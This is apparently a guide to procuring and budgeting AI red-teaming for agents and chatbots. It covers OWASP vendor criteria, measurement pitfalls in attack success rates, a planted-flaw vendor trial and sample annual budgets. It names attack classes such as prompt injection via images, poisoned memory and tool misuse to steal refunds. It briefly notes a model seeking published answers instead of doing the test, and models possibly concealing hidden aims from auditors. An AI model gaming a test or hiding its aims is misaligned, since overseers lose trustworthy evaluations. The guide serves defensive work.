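| Staff would notice a theft in progress | Live system, with a small agreed loss | Unannounced exercise | Outsiders, with one manager informed | Yearly |
| A corporate customer can rely on the agent | As for stolen refunds | Expert-led assessment with a summary to share | Outside firm | As the contract requires |

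How independent the tester must be depends on who needs convincing. The shop's own engineers may trust a colleague's test, but a supermarket that licenses the agent has less reason to trust it.

OWASP recommends two further steps before the attacks begin. The testers should confirm that each control works in normal use; otherwise they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. They should also agree with the client on the minimum coverage, and report anything they don't test as a finding. The shop can start testing before its product is finished. Forrester recommends attacking prototypes, which can reveal a basic design flaw while it is still cheap to fix.

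### OWASP's criteria for vendors

In February, OWASP published a guide for buyers, OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026). It covers both consultancies and automated tools, and expects more of a vendor that tests agents than of one that tests chatbots. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the main criteria:

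| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Customer chatbots, staff assistants, systems that search company documents | Agents that call tools, MCP connections, groups of agents |
| What the vendor should test | Long conversations, attackers with false identities, attacks through retrieved documents, repeated attempts | Misuse of tools, hostile messages between agents, poisoned memory, routes from a user's agent to an administrator's tools |
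| What it should measure | Rates of jailbreaks, filter bypasses and invented answers; severity of leaks | Rates of unsafe and mistaken tool calls, and of one agent corrupting another |

Signs of quality include multi-message attacks that the vendor can reproduce, and custom tests that find something new. A person should verify every serious finding, and the report should explain how each technical failure could harm the business. OWASP warns against stock jailbreak libraries presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, tests that examine only the model's text, and severity scores with no explanation of how the vendor calculated them.

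usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), from a German firm that sells penetration tests, calls the guide solid but objects to the division into simple and advanced systems. A supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. usd also says the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and omits the websites and servers around the AI. The complaint about tools suits usd's business, but the other two are fair. The shop can deal with them by using the stricter list for anything that reads private data or calls a tool, and by adding a conventional test of the website.

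A vendor can easily say yes to every item on a checklist, so the shop should ask questions that need a specific answer.

### What to ask before signing

XBOW's *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) suggests asking for a sample report from a real customer's test, detailed enough to reproduce the findings. XBOW sells autonomous tests and wrote the list to attract customers, but the shop can ask XBOW the same questions. If the work involves experts, the shop should also ask who they are, what similar systems they have tested and whether the contract lets the firm replace them.

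To interpret an attack success rate, a buyer needs to know how often the judge misses successful attacks and how often it counts failed ones as successes, not just its overall accuracy. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* gives the example of two systems that each fall to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other, the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Erez and colleagues found that changing the judge could move a reported rate by as much as 33% in either direction.

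The shop should also ask how many tries each attack got. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* describes a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival's. With its own method, the study had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, but with the rival's it had used a single reply.

Reading some of the attacks is also worthwhile. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it is harmless, but the test counts an answer as a failure.

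A buyer can learn little about how well a testing tool works from knowing which model it uses. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a practice company network. It confirmed 31 flaws at $3.63 each when specialised testing software directed it, but only 18 at $8.26 each when the researchers prompted it directly.

The software around a model can also make it find fewer flaws. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested code scanners on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells one of the scanners. Claude Code's built-in security review has instructions to ignore one class of flaw and to report two others only with extremely high confidence. Claude Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 flaws in these three classes with those instructions,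 and 16 with a general audit prompt. The shop should therefore ask the vendor what it has instructed its tool to leave out.

A buyer needs to know what data the vendor keeps and for how long, which model companies receive it, and whether anyone will train on it. According to Securify's *Human‑ vs. AI‑driven testing*, many automated services need the client's code or an application they can reach over the internet. Securify sells human-led tests, which it can carry out entirely on a client's premises. But some automated tools also run inside the client's own systems, so a company with confidential code or data doesn't have to rule out automated testing.

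The quote should include a retest by a set date, with variations of each attack. The shop should also get the full record of every successful attack, including messages and tool calls. NHI Mgmt Group recommends keeping such records so that engineers can repeat the attack after a fix. The records also make it easier to change vendors.

### A trial with ten planted flaws

The shop can learn more about a vendor by giving it a test copy with flaws that the shop has planted. They should be of different kinds:

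| Planted flaw | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The payment code refunds any card | Direct testing of tools |
| The order lookup returns any customer's order | Permissions |
| The help search returns a page meant for staff | Document retrieval |
| The agent obeys text in a customer's photo | Prompt injection through images |
| The agent honours a promise it never made if a customer keeps mentioning it | Long conversations |
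| Three £49 refunds avoid the £50 approval rule | Business rules |
| A script in a draft reply runs in the dashboard | Conventional web testing |
| A server uses a component with a published flaw | Known weaknesses |
| The agent can delete entries from its own log | Infrastructure |
| A reply reveals four digits of a card, which are enough to reset a password | Combining weaknesses |

The shop should write its own flaws instead of relying on a public practice application. Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* explains that the answers to a popular practice application are all over the internet, so Escape, which sells security tests, built a new application. Even then, a model tested without specialised software tried to find published solutions instead of attacking the application. The engineer who plants the flaws should also remove any comments that describe them.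 One application in the Snyk study still had a developer's comment naming an attack that worked.

The shop shouldn't use a vendor's AI model to write the flaws, because the model may recognise its own patterns. Tal and colleagues used several models to plant flaws and then tested some of the same models, a risk they acknowledge. Some of their instructions also included examples from a Snyk database, which might have helped Snyk's scanner.

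For a fair comparison, the buyer should give each vendor the same access and time. In Escape's *Benchmarking AI Pentesting Tools*, every product got the same address, documentation and passwords, but one also received the source code. Each product ran only once per application. The buyer should run an automated tool at least three times, because luck can change the score of a single run.

Both sides also need to know in advance what counts as finding a flaw. In the Snyk study, OpenAI's Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws, but got credit for only 34 under a rule that required nearly exact line numbers. For the shop, a flaw should count as found if an engineer can reproduce it from the report.

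The shop then records three things:

- **Flaws found.** It notes which ones as well as how many. A vendor that misses the unchecked refund is a poor choice for this shop even if it finds the other nine.
- **False reports.** The test copy should contain some harmless decoys. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of code scanners, has 120 decoys and 676 real flaws. The same proportion would give the shop two decoys. Other unexpected findings need checking by hand, since they may be real. Snyk's researchers reviewed 15 such findings that several AI tools had reported, and 13 turned out to be real.
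- **Staff hours.** If two vendors each find seven flaws but one also sends 28 false reports, checking those at 45 minutes each takes 21 hours.

Doyensec's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* (2026) compares two AI testing products on their findings, each checked by hand, and on cost, speed, report quality and effect on the applications under test. A tool can find several flaws and still be a poor choice if it damages the application, for example by deleting its order database.

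### What ten flaws can show

Suppose the shop rejects any vendor that finds fewer than six of the ten flaws. If a vendor has the same independent chance of finding each flaw, it passes this often:

| Vendor's chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least six |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 30% | 5% |

The trial will almost always expose the vendor at 30%. But of the other two, the better one will find more flaws only about 60% of the time. They will tie 18% of the time, and the weaker one will find more 22% of the time. The shop would need nearly 300 flaws to tell these two apart reliably.

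Real comparisons have the same problem. According to daily.dev, the five products in Escape's benchmark found 15, 14, 9, 6 and 1 of 20 known flaws. Escape's own product came first, but its one-flaw lead over the runner-up is meaningless. The product that found one flaw clearly did badly on this test.

Even 108 flaws were too few to rank the best two scanners in the Snyk study. Snyk's scanner found 89 and Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85. Snyk's found 16 flaws that Claude Code missed, and Claude Code found 12 that Snyk's missed. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time.

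Together, the two scanners found 101 of the 108 flaws. If two vendors both pass the shop's trial, the shop should therefore look at what each missed before looking at the totals. It can then choose by price and staff hours, or use both.

A full trial makes sense for a tool or subscription the shop expects to keep for years. For a single $20,000 assessment, comparing several firms this way could cost more than the assessment itself.

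### Three annual plans

These budgets are illustrative. The first two assume $2,000 a day for a specialist, which is within the range for senior testers, and $75 an hour for the company's own staff.

Suppose a small bakery has a chatbot that answers questions about its cakes from public web pages. It can't take orders or see customers' details. The worst plausible harm is that it wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake is safe, which could happen without an attacker.

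| Bakery | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly run of a free scanner | 12 × $15 in model calls | $180 |
| Staff write allergy questions, run the scans and read the results | 40 hours × $75 | $3,000 |
| Specialist checks what the chatbot can read and how the website displays its replies | 1 day × $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Time for fixes | 20 hours × $75 | $1,500 |
| Total | | $6,680 |

This plan leaves out the rest of the website, most long conversations and attacks that rarely work. The next $5,000 should go to a basic conventional penetration test of the ordering pages, because an attacker has more to gain there than from the chatbot. Having the chatbot answer allergy questions with a link to the ingredients list would be safer than continuing to test its answers.

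The shop has more at stake because its agent can pay out money:

| Online shop | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led assessment of the agent, its tools and the dashboard | 10 days × $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Retest | 2 days × $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Short reviews after two risky changes | 4 days × $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Autonomous test of the website every quarter | 4 × $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Weekly attack suite | 52 × $35 in model calls | $1,820 |
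| Staff maintain the test copy and check results | 150 hours × $75 | $11,250 |
| Time for fixes | 200 hours × $75 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $64,070 |

More than 40% of this budget pays for the shop's own staff. The plan doesn't test the model developer's security, the payment provider's systems or whether staff would notice a theft. With another $6,000, the shop should hire a different firm for three days to look only for ways to steal a refund. Even skilled teams miss different flaws, and a missed flaw in refunds would cost the shop the most. The shop can also test its staff cheaply by having a manager stage a few suspicious refunds.

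A frontier developer's budget is much larger and harder to estimate. This one assumes three major releases a year and $400,000 a year for each specialist employee:

| Frontier developer | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit with moderate assurance | 1 × $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Outside tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | 3 releases × $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Red team exercises against the systems that hold the weights | 4 × $150,000 | $600,000 |
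| Bounties for security flaws and jailbreaks | 20 × $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Computing for automated attacks | Assumed | $1,000,000 |
| Staff who support the assessors, check findings and fix flaws | 12 × $400,000 | $4,800,000 |
| Total | | $9,600,000 |

An audit at this level relies on samples and on people telling the truth, so it could miss deliberate concealment. The plan also can't establish whether a model has hidden aims, because nobody has a reliable test for that. The next $1 million should pay for the computing and staff that outside evaluators need to test models before employees start using them widely. More test attacks on the public product would add less, since the developer already tests it heavily and internal models often have wider permissions.

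### How buyers waste the money

A company should run a free automated scan and fix the obvious problems before the specialists arrive. Otherwise, it can easily end up paying experts to find what the scan would have shown. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance lists outdated components, weak encryption settings and missing website protections among the checks suited to automation. If specialists charging $2,000 a day spend two days of a ten-day audit on these, the company pays $4,000 for a list that software could have produced overnight.

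Testing the wrong system can be worse than not testing at all, because the results may give false reassurance. Suppose the shop's test copy uses a cheaper model, has no filter and includes a fake refund tool that always reports success. The testers may report attacks that the live filter would have stopped, while the real payment code goes untested. OWASP advises sending attacks through the whole system instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the live filters. The shop should compare the copy's settings with the live system's on the morning of the test. It can then repeat a few safe checks on the live agent, using a test customer and a £1 order.

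Some companies buy tests that produce more findings than they have time to fix. If a test produces 30 findings that each take eight hours to fix, a company with 100 engineering hours to spare will fix 12 and leave 18, because fixing them all would take 240 hours. Securify asks prospective clients whether they have people who can interpret a list of flaws and act on it. A company without such people should buy a smaller test and spend the difference on fixes. It shouldn't judge the result by the number of findings, since a weaker test would also produce fewer. NHI Mgmt Group suggests looking for a repeatable reduction in the authority that the agent exposes to attackers.

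The last mistake is to treat a low attack success rate as proof of safety. OWASP advises companies to assume that attackers know the attacks in the test, and not to dismiss severe outcomes because they are rare. Suppose the shop's agent obeys 0.2% of attack emails and its payment code refunds any card. Another shop's agent obeys 5% of the same emails, but its payment code sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order. A thief can steal refunds only from the first shop, even though the second agent's attack success rate is 25 times as high.
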